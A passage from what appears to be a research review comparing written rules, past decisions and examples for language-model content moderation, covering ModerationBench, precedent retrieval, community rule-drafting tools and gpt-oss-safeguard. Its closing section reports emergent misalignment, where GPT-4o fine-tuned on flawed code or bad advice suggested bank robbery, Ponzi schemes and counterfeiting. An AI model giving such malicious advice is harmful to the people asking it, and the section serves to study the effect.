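None of these three studies tested social norms. Their tasks had goals that a program could check, or answers that everyone would accept, and nobody had a stake in the result. The unusual rules in *ICLWorld* resemble local norms in one respect, since a model can't work them out from general knowledge. Its warning about copied demonstrations is therefore relevant to a forum, but it doesn't cover cases where members disagree. Researchers still need to test on real posts whether rules or examples make moderation more accurate.

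### When a rule and an example conflict

The studies above weren't designed to test prompts whose rules and examples conflict, but some of their results are relevant. In one task used by Wan and colleagues, the model had to pick out the sarcastic sentence. The instruction was to "move forward in stages", but the selected examples gave the answer straight away, and the models tended to copy the examples. This helped, with accuracy rising from 73% to 87%, but the same tendency would lower accuracy for an operator whose instruction was right and whose examples were careless.

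Xing and colleagues saw something similar in two of their 42 precise tasks. The model succeeded with the written instruction alone but failed when the researchers added a demonstration, whichever format they used. Both demonstrations contained details, such as positions or colours, that didn't suit the task, and these apparently misled the model.

Wrong examples can also be worse than none when no rule contradicts them. When Shabtay and colleagues gave the untrained model four examples of a different rule, its accuracy fell to 16.4%, about half its accuracy with no examples. The versions trained to learn from examples fell even further, because they had become better at following whatever rule the examples showed.

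These results suggest that examples can override an instruction, or mislead a model that would have done better without them. They don't show that examples always override instructions. "Move forward in stages" is a suggestion about how to answer, and a model might give more weight to a firm prohibition.

For reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* advised developers in 2025 to try a prompt without examples first and add a few if the task needed them. It also advised matching the examples closely to the instructions, since discrepancies could lead to poor results. Anthropic's guide is more favourable to examples and recommends including a few varied ones. Wan and colleagues tested models from before reasoning models became common, so their results don't settle which advice is better for current models.

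The forum's moderators may not notice that their rule and their example seem to conflict. If they write "no self-promotion" and then label the plumber's signed answer "allowed", they may mean that signatures don't count as promotion. The model could instead conclude that members may advertise if they also give good advice, and leave up the next helpful answer that ends with a price list.

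## Which makes a model enforce a platform's rules more accurately?

Majumdar and colleagues built ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 posts in four equal groups, to compare Bluesky's written policy with its past decisions. The first group was random. The second contained posts that Bluesky's own system had labelled as harmful, and the third contained unlabelled posts that closely resembled them. The fourth came from verified organizations such as universities and news media, where violations should be rare.

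### The policy or past decisions

The researchers divided Bluesky's policy into three layers. The first defines each label, such as "threat" or "rude", in a sentence (242 words in all). The second gives the platform's reasons, taken from its community guidelines (1,574 words). The third details what each label covers and excludes (1,198 words).

In the other condition, models received ten past decisions for each of nine labels, plus ten safe posts from verified organizations. These prompts also contained the label definitions, so the experiment compares two ways of adding to a short rule and doesn't test examples alone. The researchers left out the reasons and detailed rules because prompts with so many posts and images could exceed the models' input limits.

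The table shows results on the random posts with the full policy and with posts typical of each label, which were the best-performing kind of example. Majumdar and colleagues report precision, recall and F1, and the two columns of counts are calculated from them. They give the share of unsafe posts as 2.7% in one place and 2.4% in another, but their recall figures fit only 2.4%, or 24 posts.

| Moderator | Guidance | Violations caught, of 24 | Safe posts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
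|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Policy | 16 | 13 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Examples | 16 | 14 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | Policy | 16 | 22 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Examples | 22 | 48 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Policy | 14 | 31 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Examples | 21 | 56 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Bluesky's own system | – | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

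For Gemini, the best model, one more flagged safe post accounts for the difference between 0.60 and 0.59. Its recall is also uncertain, since it caught 16 of 24 violations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 82%.

Gemma 4, a model whose weights anyone can download, changed much more. With examples, it caught six more violations but also flagged 26 more safe posts. GPT-5.6 Terra also caught more violations and flagged more safe posts, and its F1 barely changed. A platform might prefer the versions with examples if a human reviews every flagged post and can restore the safe ones, but probably not if it deletes flagged posts automatically.

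When violations were common, choosing between the policy and examples made little difference. On the posts Bluesky had already labelled, Gemma 4 had an F1 of 0.92 with the policy and 0.91 with examples. On the unlabelled lookalikes, it had 0.81 and 0.82. Flagging too much lowers precision less when a large share of the posts are violations.

### Why examples led to over-flagging

People who see only violations tend to infer a narrow rule, as the size principle predicts. Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 Terra made the opposite error, flagging more posts when given examples than when given the full policy. An operator therefore can't count on examples to make a model cautious about flagging posts. This result doesn't refute the size principle, because the models also had the definitions and some safe posts.

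The mix of examples may be partly responsible. It included ten posts for each of nine violation labels and ten safe posts, so nine in ten examples were violations, compared with about one in forty of the random posts. A model could easily infer from this that violations are common.

The safe examples were also too far from the boundary to help much. A university's lecture announcement, for example, doesn't show how much swearing Bluesky allows.

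Gemma 4 had an additional problem. The open-weight models couldn't handle all the examples at once, so the researchers split the task into three calls, covering sexual, graphic and hostile content, and counted a post as flagged if any call found a violation. If each call wrongly flagged 2% of safe posts, independently of the others, together they would wrongly flag almost 6%. The researchers describe this setup only for open-weight models, so it probably doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Terra also over-flagged.

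The detailed rules had the opposite effect, roughly halving the share of posts that models flagged compared with the definitions alone, and raising F1 by up to 25%. The definition of "rude" mentions crude language and disrespectful comments. The detailed rule adds that crude language is allowed as exaggeration or exasperation if it doesn't attack anyone. A post swearing at a broken printer seems to count as rude under the definition, but the detailed rule clearly allows it. The exception shows what is allowed, as a contrast case would, and the prompts with examples included neither.

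The disagreements between the two versions of Gemma 4 fit this explanation. Of the posts Bluesky had labelled, Gemma 4 called 27 safe when given the policy but unsafe when given examples. The researchers' own verdicts matched the policy version's on 22 of them. Many of the 27 contained only mild profanity or insults, such as "Performative horseshit".

### Similar examples did worst

Majumdar and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the examples: picking posts at random, picking the posts most typical of each label, and searching for the past decisions most similar to the post under review. The similarity search did worst, even though it sounds the most sensible and is roughly how a lawyer looks for precedents.

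Across ten models, the share of random posts wrongly flagged was 13.6% with typical examples, 17.2% with random ones and 28.7% with similar ones. Many of these errors involved the label "rude", which models wrongly applied 523 times with typical examples and 1,247 times with similar ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception and always flagged fewer than 6% of the random posts.

This does not necessarily contradict the theory that cases near a rule's boundary teach the most, because that theory recommends cases from both sides of the boundary, and the similar examples came almost entirely from one. For the member who swears at his printer, the search would return ten posts labelled "rude", probably with the same swear words aimed at people. The safe examples would still come from organizations, which rarely swear. A model given only these examples would reasonably treat the words themselves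 as breaking the rule.

Mistakes in the labels may have made this worse. By the researchers' standard, about 16% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled were safe. When the post under review is also safe, a search for the most similar labelled posts is likely to return many of these mislabelled ones.

Wrong labels might also explain why typical examples beat random ones, although in theory varied examples should teach more. If 16% of labels are wrong, a random set of 90 violations contains about 15 mistakes. Posts close to the average for their label probably contain fewer. The study didn't test either explanation.

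A fair test of the theory would add allowed posts that closely resemble the violations. The researchers judged about 650 of ModerationBench's 1,000 unlabelled lookalikes to be safe, so someone could use half of these as contrast cases and test the models on the rest.

### How much of the policy models used

A detailed policy helped, but models didn't appear to use all of it. Majumdar and colleagues asked them to quote the policy passages behind each decision on the posts Bluesky had labelled. Gemma 4 never quoted 50.3% of the policy's 177 rules; Qwen3.5, another open-weight model, never quoted 47.5%; and 40.1% were never quoted by either model.

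The researchers had selected these posts for nine kinds of harm, so rules about copyright or impersonation had little chance to apply. The models also chose their quotations after giving a verdict, and a rule can affect a verdict without appearing in the explanation. These results therefore don't show that Bluesky could delete half its policy.

When two models disagreed, they often quoted different parts of the policy. One user wrote, "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma 4 labeled this a threat and quoted the ban on promoting violence. Qwen3.5 labeled it safe and quoted the passage that allows provocative political opinions. The policy supports both readings. Two of the researchers compared the models' decisions in cases where the models disagreed about whether a post was rude or safe, and the two researchers agreed on which decision was better in only 40%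 of those cases.

A written policy also helps less if developers have already trained the model on a different one. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to detect unsafe content under its own categories, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts. Giving it Bluesky's policy raised this to 0.24, but Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model it came from, scored 0.44.

### What the examples cost

Majumdar and colleagues' detailed figures show that examples made only Gemini about three times as expensive, although they say in their summary that this was true of the commercial models generally. The table gives the cost of labelling all 4,000 posts.

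| Guidance | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Label definitions only | $26 | $17 |
| Full policy | $41 | $63 |
| Random examples | $158 | $819 |
| Typical examples | $113 | $2,001 |
| Most similar examples | $494 | $2,553 |

Typical examples cost 2.8 times as much as the full policy with Gemini and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6 Terra, or about 50 cents a post instead of 1.6 cents. It isn't clear why the two models differ so much. At GPT-5.6 Terra's rates, moderating the 1.14 billion Bluesky posts the researchers collected from ten months of 2025 would cost about $18 million with the policy and $570 million with examples. The true figures would probably be lower, since ordinary traffic likely contains fewer images than the benchmark.

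Examples also slow a model down. Gemma 4 took about 6.5 times as long per post with typical examples as with the full policy, and about 16 times as long with similar ones. A fixed set of examples takes less computation because the computer can process it once and reuse the result, while similar examples change with every post.

Much of this expense comes from pictures and using about 100 examples. The forum's three removed posts are short and contain only text, so they would add very little to a prompt.

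Examples of harmful content can also trigger a provider's own safety filters. With examples in the prompt, Google's filter blocked 11.4% of requests to Gemini on the posts Bluesky had labelled, compared with at most 0.7% with the policy text.

### Precedents that come with a rule

In an earlier study, *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025) found a clear advantage for past decisions. They built an image filter to enforce 11 policies, on subjects from violence to spam, with only 16 labelled images for each policy.

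Their "precedents" include a reason and the policy's definition as well as a case and a verdict. To create one, a model describes an image, decides whether it breaks the policy and gives a reason. If the verdict matches the human label, the researchers store the description, reason and definition together. If it doesn't, the model criticizes and rewrites its description, then tries again. When a new image arrives, the system finds the most similar stored image and adds its policy definition and reason to the prompt.

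Compared with a prompt that listed all 11 definitions, using precedents raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.584 to 0.726 and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 0.569 to 0.691. LLaVA, a smaller open model, improved from 0.552 to 0.613.

The largest gains came on policies that don't match the usual meaning of "unsafe". One counts images about preventing or treating disease as violations, which could include a picture of a vaccination. GPT-4o's F1 on this policy was 0.273 with the definitions and 0.743 with precedents. On sexual content, which models already recognize well, its F1 fell slightly, from 0.787 to 0.768. Examples seem to help most when a model's existing expectations would lead it to the wrong label.

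But part of the advantage came from finding the right rule. Yang and colleagues also ran a version in which the model considered only one policy at a time.

| Model and guidance | One policy to consider | All 11 policies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, definitions | 0.712 | 0.584 |
| GPT-4o, precedents | 0.771 | 0.726 |
| LLaVA, definitions | 0.639 | 0.552 |
| LLaVA, precedents | 0.654 | 0.613 |

Precedents helped both models less than half as much when they were told which policy to apply. GPT-4o's F1 gain fell from 0.142 with all 11 policies to 0.059 with one, and LLaVA's fell from 0.061 to 0.015.

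In another comparison, one version of the system started from an F1 of 0.552 and gained 0.170 when it retrieved both the definition and the reason, 0.154 with the definition alone, and 0.150 with the reason alone. A stated rule was again enough for most of the improvement, as long as the system used a similar case to select the rule.

These details help explain why similar cases worked well here and badly on Bluesky. Yang and colleagues retrieved one case with a reason attached, from a collection that had both safe and unsafe images under each policy. Majumdar and colleagues retrieved ten violations for every label, without reasons, and their safe cases were very different from the violations. Yang and colleagues' policies were also brief and had no detailed exceptions, so the precedents were compared with weaker written rules.

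In the study, adding a few randomly chosen examples to a prompt that already contained the definitions greatly reduced LLaVA's F1, to 0.336. LLaVA is an old model that accepts only short prompts, so Gemma 4 or Gemini might do better.

### Letting past decisions settle the verdict

In all the experiments above, a model reads the examples and then judges the new case itself. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, gave past decisions more authority. Their method finds the 15 past cases most similar to a new one, and a person or model marks which of them are relevant. The new case then gets the most common verdict among the relevant cases or, if there is a tie, the verdict of the closest case.

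Suppose the forum used this method for the plumber's signed answer. The search might return 15 earlier answers with a trade or firm name in them. If the model marks seven as relevant, and the moderators kept five of those and removed two, the plumber's post stays. The model only has to recognize that one signed answer is like another, not decide whether a signature is self-promotion.

Chen and Zhang tested the method on comments from three Reddit communities, where the task was to keep or remove each comment. They also tested it on social media posts that two groups of people had rated for toxicity from 1 to 5. One group had seen toxic posts online, and the other had also been the target of some. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from using past cases instead of written guidelines.

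| Community or group | People deciding | GPT-4 Turbo deciding |
|---|---|---|
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Had seen toxic posts | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Had seen and been targeted by them | 19.1 | 20.8 |

These gains are much larger than any in ModerationBench, but the samples were small. The people judging r/Coronavirus, for instance, saw only ten comments, in one batch. In the toxicity task, both groups had the same written guidelines but rated differently, so no one could have learned from the guidelines what made either group distinctive. Chen and Zhang also used an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have long surpassed.

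In the four groups where the method worked, people who saw the same 15 cases but could decide as they liked were no more accurate than people who had only the guidelines. They apparently recognized which cases were relevant and then gave a different verdict. But in r/AmItheAsshole, where users ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal dispute, free decisions were 20 points more accurate than decisions from guidelines, while decisions bound by the cases gave no significant gain. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community's moderators tolerate a lot of ambiguous comments, which may make the method less useful there.

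The study couldn't test free decisions with GPT-4 Turbo because 15 cases wouldn't fit in its prompt, so it doesn't show whether a model has to be bound by precedents too. In the other study, Gemini 3.5 Flash did about as well with examples it wasn't bound to follow as with the policy, but the two studies differ in too many ways to settle the question.

Entrants in a 2025 competition could combine such methods. According to TheJoAI's *Jigsaw*, they had to predict the probability that a Reddit comment breaks a given rule, using software that ran without internet access. *Jigsaw 15th Solution*, by the 15th-place team of hasibirok0, Kinosuke and kfsky (2025), reports that most of the leading entries relied on text-generating models and that the third- and ninth-place entries also searched for similar texts. The team's own models were small versions of Qwen, with up to 7 billion parameters. The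 competition ranked whole systems, so the standings can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the examples.

### Whose verdicts counted as correct

These studies also disagree because they measured accuracy against different people's judgment. Chen and Zhang compared the model's decision on each Reddit comment with what the community's moderators had done. Their precedents came from the same moderators. If those moderators had a habit that their guidelines didn't mention, it would show up in both the precedents and the correct answers, and a model with only the guidelines would miss it. Yang and colleagues likewise took their precedents and test images from a single dataset.

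ModerationBench measured accuracy against the researchers' own reading of the policy. Their guide to difficult cases treated strong language as safe if it wasn't aimed at anyone, and the detailed rules in the prompt contain almost the same exception. The examples, however, came from Bluesky's moderation system, and the researchers rejected about one in six of its labels. Examples taken from that system's past decisions also can't illustrate the kinds of violation it misses.

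So each study's design probably favoured the method that did well in it. Examples did best when they came from the source of the correct verdicts, and the policy was competitive with examples when the verdicts came from reading the policy. This explanation is plausible but not established, because there are only three studies and they also differ in their models and tasks.

An older experiment partly supports this. Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023), in *Watch Your Language*, gave GPT-3.5 the written rules of 95 Reddit communities and compared its decisions with the moderators'. In the median community, precision was 83% but recall was 40%, so the model missed most of what moderators had removed. In r/askscience, where judging a comment often takes expert knowledge, recall was 11%. Some of the low recall was due to the model rather than the rules, since a version of GPT-3.5 released three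 months earlier had a median recall of 63% with the same prompts.

Precision of 83% also sounds better than it is, because Kumar and colleagues aimed to use equal numbers of removed and kept comments. On a platform where 2.4% of posts broke the rules, as in the random Bluesky sample, a model with the same median figures would have a precision of only about 11%. This is another reason not to compare scores from different studies directly.

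The forum's moderators face the same choice of standard. Suppose they have removed signed answers for years, although their rule says only "no self-promotion". A model working from their decisions will match those decisions more often than one working from the rule, but members who think signatures are harmless would call the second model more accurate. The moderators could ask a mixed panel to judge new posts without seeing the old decisions, then score both models against the panel. If 10 in every 100 posts are violations, the panel would need to read about 1,000 posts to find 100 violations. With only a couple of dozen violations, a single post could change the test's result, as happened with Gemini.

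## How can operators and communities produce good rules and good examples?

Somebody has to write a rule or choose a set of examples before a panel can test it. On many forums that person is a volunteer who has never drafted a policy or trained a model. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 university students with no programming experience to build a personal comment filter in three different ways.

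### A filter in fifteen minutes

The participants imagined running a YouTube channel whose videos about gun control had gone viral. Each first marked 100 real comments "keep" or "remove" so that the researchers could score the filters against that person's preferences. They then spent 15 minutes with each tool, in random order.

With the first tool, participants labelled more comments to train a classifier, and the tool kept showing them the comments whose predicted labels were least certain. The second tool used keyword rules. For example, a rule could remove any comment that contained both an insult and a political term, unless it also mentioned gun rights. With the third tool, participants described the comments they didn't want, and a version of GPT-4 applied the description.

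Prompting GPT-4 produced the best filters, as measured by F1. The table shows its average lead over the other two methods.

| Prompting's lead in F1 over | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling examples | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.141 |
| Keyword rules | 0.155 | 0.133 | 0.105 |

Nearly all of this came from recall, which ended 0.205 higher than with labelling and 0.232 higher than with keywords. Precision didn't differ significantly from that of either other tool, and accuracy was almost identical across all three.

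F1 could differ so much when accuracy didn't because two filters can make the same number of mistakes but catch different numbers of unwanted comments. On average, participants wanted to remove 35 of their 100 comments. Suppose one filter catches 20 of these and wrongly removes 10 others, while a second catches 27 and wrongly removes 17. Both make 25 mistakes, so both are 75% accurate, but the first has an F1 of 0.62 and the second 0.68. Which filter is better depends on the user. One participant would rather lose some harmless posts than see unwanted ones, since there was always plenty more to read. Another worried about ending up in an echo chamber and preferred to remove too little.

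The labelling tool used examples to train a Naive Bayes classifier, so its results don't show how well examples work in a prompt. This simple statistical method had to learn each person's preferences from a hundred or so comments, while GPT-4 had already learned a lot about insults and threats in training. Participants were also invited to add examples to their descriptions in the prompting tool. The study therefore compares three complete tools, and some of prompting's lead probably comes from GPT-4 itself.

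Prompting was also quick. On average, the filters reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes, but then they stopped improving. Participants mostly added new kinds of comment to remove and seldom narrowed their existing descriptions, which they found harder. Several couldn't get GPT-4 to distinguish mild insults from vicious ones. One pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt, but the filter still didn't remove it, and another couldn't work out why the filter had removed "Jessica is the best".

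When they got stuck, many participants began to use the other two methods inside their prompts. Some listed particular words, such as "stupid" and "dumb", to stop the model from generalizing. Others added comments that the filter had misclassified, and four people put more than five examples in their prompts. A newer model would probably make fewer strange mistakes, but it couldn't fully make up for the participants' difficulty in describing the difference between a mild insult and a vicious one.

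### Why people can't always state the norm they apply

Prompting had the highest F1, but when Wang and colleagues asked participants which tool they would use in real life, there was no clear favourite. Participants found labelling easiest when they had only a feeling about what they disliked, and prompting easiest when their preferences were clear and general. One participant said a keyword rule might need a thousand words, while GPT-4 could get the idea from ten. Keyword rules were easiest for a particular topic, such as a bombing that someone didn't want to read about.

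A person who judges comments by feel may never have needed to put the reasons into words, much like the teachers in Sumers and colleagues' game who saw only the objects' values. Writing a rule also means thinking about cases that haven't come up yet. A moderator on the home repair forum can remove an obvious advert in two seconds without considering signatures, which may not come up until the plumber joins.

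Labelling avoids this problem, but people often work out their criteria while they label, so their early verdicts may not match their later ones. Wang and colleagues therefore told participants to revise earlier decisions if they changed their minds. Opinions also change over months. If a moderator allows the first few signed answers, then gets tired of them and starts removing them, the forum's log will contain two norms with nothing to mark when the change happened.

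Moderators who work together can also disagree with each other. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of Reddit moderators, separates disputed decisions from undisputed ones. A forum could do the same by having two moderators label the same posts independently. The posts they agree on can serve as examples, and they can settle their disagreements about the rest before teaching the norm to a model.

People can also label only the examples they see. One participant in the filter study wanted to remove calls for violence but couldn't find any to label. Another wondered what would happen if all the comments they removed mentioned Texas by coincidence.

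### Voting on cases before agreeing on words

If people recognize violations more easily than they describe them, a community could decide particular cases first and then look for wording that fits. *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a website for doing this. Users attach cases to a draft rule and record separately whether the draft would allow each case and whether they think a good rule should. When most people's votes differ from what the draft implies, the site displays a warning that the rule may need editing.

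The two records help people see whether they disagree about a case or only about the wording of a rule. If the forum's members all want the plumber's signed answer to stay up, but "no self-promotion" seems to forbid it, they only need to fix the wording. If half of them want it removed, rewording the rule won't help until they have discussed whether to allow signatures.

Students in two university classes used the website to write rules on the use of generative AI in their courses. In one class, a draft allowed AI for brainstorming only if the ideas ultimately came from the students. One student added a case that the draft would forbid but that they thought should be allowed, and others agreed. Another student then revised the draft, and the revised version won majority support.

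In each class, Kuo and colleagues randomly assigned half the students to a simpler version of the site with no tools for handling cases. The researchers counted a rule as having majority support if its upvotes exceeded its downvotes by more than half the size of the group.

| Class and version | Students | Rules written | Rules with majority support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, without case tools | 22 | 31 | 7 (23%) |
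| Class 1, with case tools | 20 | 19 | 14 (74%) |
| Class 2, without case tools | 14 | 19 | 7 (37%) |
| Class 2, with case tools | 12 | 11 | 8 (73%) |

In Class 2, the case tools led to only one more supported rule. The percentages, 73% against 37%, differ mainly because students with the case tools wrote fewer rules that failed. That saves effort, but the benefit is smaller than the percentages make it look. The full version also had AI assistants that suggested cases and wording, which the simpler version lacked, so the assistants may explain part of the difference. With only two groups per version, one persuasive student could also have affected the results.

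Support within the group also doesn't guarantee quality. Students from outside the classes saw no significant difference in quality between the two sets of rules. Some found the rules written with cases clearer about what was allowed, while others thought there was too much to keep track of. One instructor said several of these rules should be merged. Because the rules were for students, the study doesn't show whether a language model would apply the ones written with cases more accurately.

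### Looking for cases that the wording handles badly

Members may not think of the cases that would expose a bad rule. In a later project, *Botender*, Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2025) had a model look for such cases. Botender lets members of a community on Discord, a chat platform, write instructions for a shared bot in ordinary language. A model looks for phrases in the instructions that are ambiguous, too narrow or likely to have unwanted effects on the community. It then invents a message meant to expose the problem, runs the bot on it and checks whether the problem appears.

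A ban on a list of swear words misses insults that aren't on the list and catches people who use the words harmlessly. In Botender, members vote on whether the bot's reply to each message was good or bad, and the system saves the cases they vote on. Whenever someone edits the instructions, Botender runs the saved cases again, which helps catch edits that fix one problem but bring back another.

In an online test, 90 people compared these cases with ordinary test cases for the same instructions. Most said Botender's set revealed more room for improvement. The difference was smaller when they rated the cases one at a time, with averages of 4.1 for Botender and 3.5 for the ordinary cases.

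Thirty-one members of six Discord communities then used the system for five days. They saved 800 cases, 95% of which Botender had generated, and said that 59% of their edits responded to particular cases. The system made people review test cases and vote on at least one before they could save an edit, so the 59% is less impressive than it sounds. But some cases did change people's minds. One group hesitated to approve a "gaslighting" bot after seeing how dismissive its replies were.

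Some participants expected the bot to learn from their votes, but Botender uses votes only to inform the people who edit the instructions. Kuo and colleagues relied on ratings and behaviour, and didn't test whether the edited instructions led to better verdicts on new messages. The participants were admins and active members, so the cases reflect what they noticed and may leave out everyone else's concerns.

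### Inferring a rule from verdicts

A model can also write the first draft itself, working backwards from decisions people have already made. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, did this with data in which people had picked the better of two chatbot replies. They look for a short list of principles, which they call a constitution, that lets a model reproduce those choices:

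maximize over c: agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with |c| ≤ n

Here p_o is the set of choices people made, p_M(c) is the set of choices model M makes when it follows constitution c, and n is the maximum number of principles.

The method shows a model one pair of replies at a time and asks why someone might have preferred one over the other. The model might suggest a principle such as "select the more polite output". The software then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group and tests how often each can be used to predict the reply that people chose. It discards principles that don't help and ranks the rest by how many more correct predictions than incorrect ones they produce. When the researchers left out the testing and filtering, performance fell on every dataset they tried, so a model's first guess at a principle isn't reliable.

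By default, the software also drops any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of the pairs. This keeps the list general, but it would be a bad setting for moderation. The forum might see a post on how to bypass a circuit breaker only once a month and still want a rule against it.

Findeis and colleagues tested inferred constitutions on human choices they had reversed, so that the worse reply always counted as the winner. GPT-4o's own judgement matched only 27% of the reversed choices. With a constitution inferred from 65 pairs, it matched 66% of the choices in 65 new pairs, so the principles carried over to new cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions. When the choices weren't reversed, a constitution made little difference to GPT-4o, whose own judgement already matched most of them. Inferred rules, like Yang and colleagues' precedents, therefore seem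 most useful where a local norm differs from the model's own judgement.

Several constitutions can fit the same choices equally well, just as several rules fit the forum's three adverts. Some of the constitutions inferred from the original, unreversed choices included a rule to prefer wordy replies. People had tended to pick longer replies, though probably not for their wordiness. The Texas worry applies here too, but this mistake is written in plain language, so a person can find and delete it.

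A list of principles also doesn't determine how to combine them. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, applied the same principles in two ways. In one, a model judged each pair using the principles, and in the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority decided. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time. A forum that infers a rule with one model and enforces it with another, or with a different prompt, should therefore test the combination it will use.

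### From three removed posts to a tested rule

The home repair forum could combine these methods. First, two moderators independently label past posts that mention a business and set aside 60 on which they agree. Neither the model nor the members who help with the draft will see these posts until the end.

The moderators then show a model the three removed adverts and ask it for several rules that fit them. The model suggests a ban on advertising your own services, a ban on shop links and a ban on any business post from a new account. They ask it to write posts that some of these rules would allow and others would remove. In one, a member of ten years links to a shop that sells a good tile cutter. In another, a member of ten years advertises his own tiling. Members vote to allow the first and remove the second. Only the ban on advertising your own services fits both decisions.

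Next, the model looks for cases that this wording handles badly and finds the plumber's signed answer. Most members vote to keep it but to remove a similar answer that ends with a price list. The model must now turn these verdicts into an exception. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes a useful format, developed for labelling names and terms in texts. A model turns each error into an "if/then" rule, specifies when the rule doesn't apply, and checks that the change won't alter verdicts already known to be correct. The forum's rule might become: "If a post advertises services that the poster is paid for, remove it, unless it answers a question and gives only the name of the poster's firm."

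A member may object that a phone number should be fine too. She can edit the sentence or add a case and ask for a vote. The model then reruns the earlier cases to check whether anything else has changed.

Finally, the moderators try the rule on the 60 posts they set aside, of which 15 break the norm. For comparison, they also test the ban on shop links that the model suggested at the start. Suppose the results are as follows:

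| Rule | Posts flagged | Violations caught, of 15 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shop links | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Final draft | 16 | 14 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The final draft is clearly better, although one more missed advert would lower its recall to 0.87. The test is also easier than real moderation, because the moderators left out the posts they disagreed on.

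It is sensible for them to look at the three mistakes and fix the rule again, but the same 60 posts can then no longer test it, because a rule adjusted to fit them will score well on them whether or not it has improved. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) describes a system that automates this kind of repair. The system writes rules as computer code from a description and labelled examples, then patches them based on their failures on separate cases and people's comments. A forum that worked this way would need new posts for its final score.

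*CHAIRO* (2026) proposes having a model derive a rule from similar past decisions each time it judges a post. This could suit a forum with many unusual cases, but the rule could change from one post to the next, which would make it harder for members to check.

All of these methods learn from past decisions. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that people have to stay involved because moderation depends on context, time and intention, and AI can only draw on the past. The argument is strongest when something new appears. If members start posting long repair guides written by chatbots, the forum's past decisions won't show whether members want them there. A model could flag the guides as unusual and refer them to members, who would still have to decide whether to allow them.

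### What developers recommend and what they have measured

AI developers already combine rules, reasons and examples in their own documents. OpenAI's Model Spec includes sample answers, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes cases such as an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather.

The most practical advice for moderators is in OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, an open-weight model that classifies text under a policy the operator writes. OpenAI recommends a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what is and isn't a violation, and four to six short labelled examples. The examples should be close to the boundary, on both sides. One of OpenAI's sample policies, on dangerous activities and teenagers, includes two contrast cases about the "Benadryl Challenge". It allows asking why the challenge is dangerous but not urging someone to try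 it.

The four parts don't include the policy's purpose, though the sample policy begins with a goal. OpenAI also advises operators to avoid words like "usually", to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and to send ambiguous posts to a person. To fit this format, the forum's rule would need only a definition of "advertises", the plumber's answer marked as allowed, and the same answer with a price list marked as a violation.

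This advice agrees with the theory of teaching, but OpenAI gives no test results for its recommendation on examples. It says the best length for a policy is 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 words, and cites only "early testing". Majumdar and colleagues' results are at least compatible with that range, since the Bluesky policy that worked well for them has about 335 words for each of the nine labels they tested.

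According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% when applying several policies at once, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model it came from. This suggests that training a model to follow written policies helps. The comparison is between models, so it doesn't show how much the examples in a policy contribute.

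OpenAI also tells operators that a traditional classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *introducing gpt oss safeguard* gives two reasons to use a written policy anyway. Collecting enough examples takes time and money, and the classifier has to be retrained every time the policy changes. To change its rule about signatures, a forum can edit one sentence of a written policy, but it would have to relabel its old posts before retraining a classifier.

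## What happens when a model is fine-tuned on the examples?

A forum that fine-tuned a model on its old posts would also find it harder to see what the model had learned from them. If the prompt includes three removed adverts as examples, their effect ends when someone deletes them, but the effect of fine-tuning lasts. Fine-tuning can also change answers to requests that have nothing to do with adverts, and the moderators couldn't tell from the training posts how far the change extends.

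### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered an extreme case of over-generalization, now known as "emergent misalignment". According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

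Wang's team at OpenAI reproduced this and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then tested the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts, most of them far from the training subject. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

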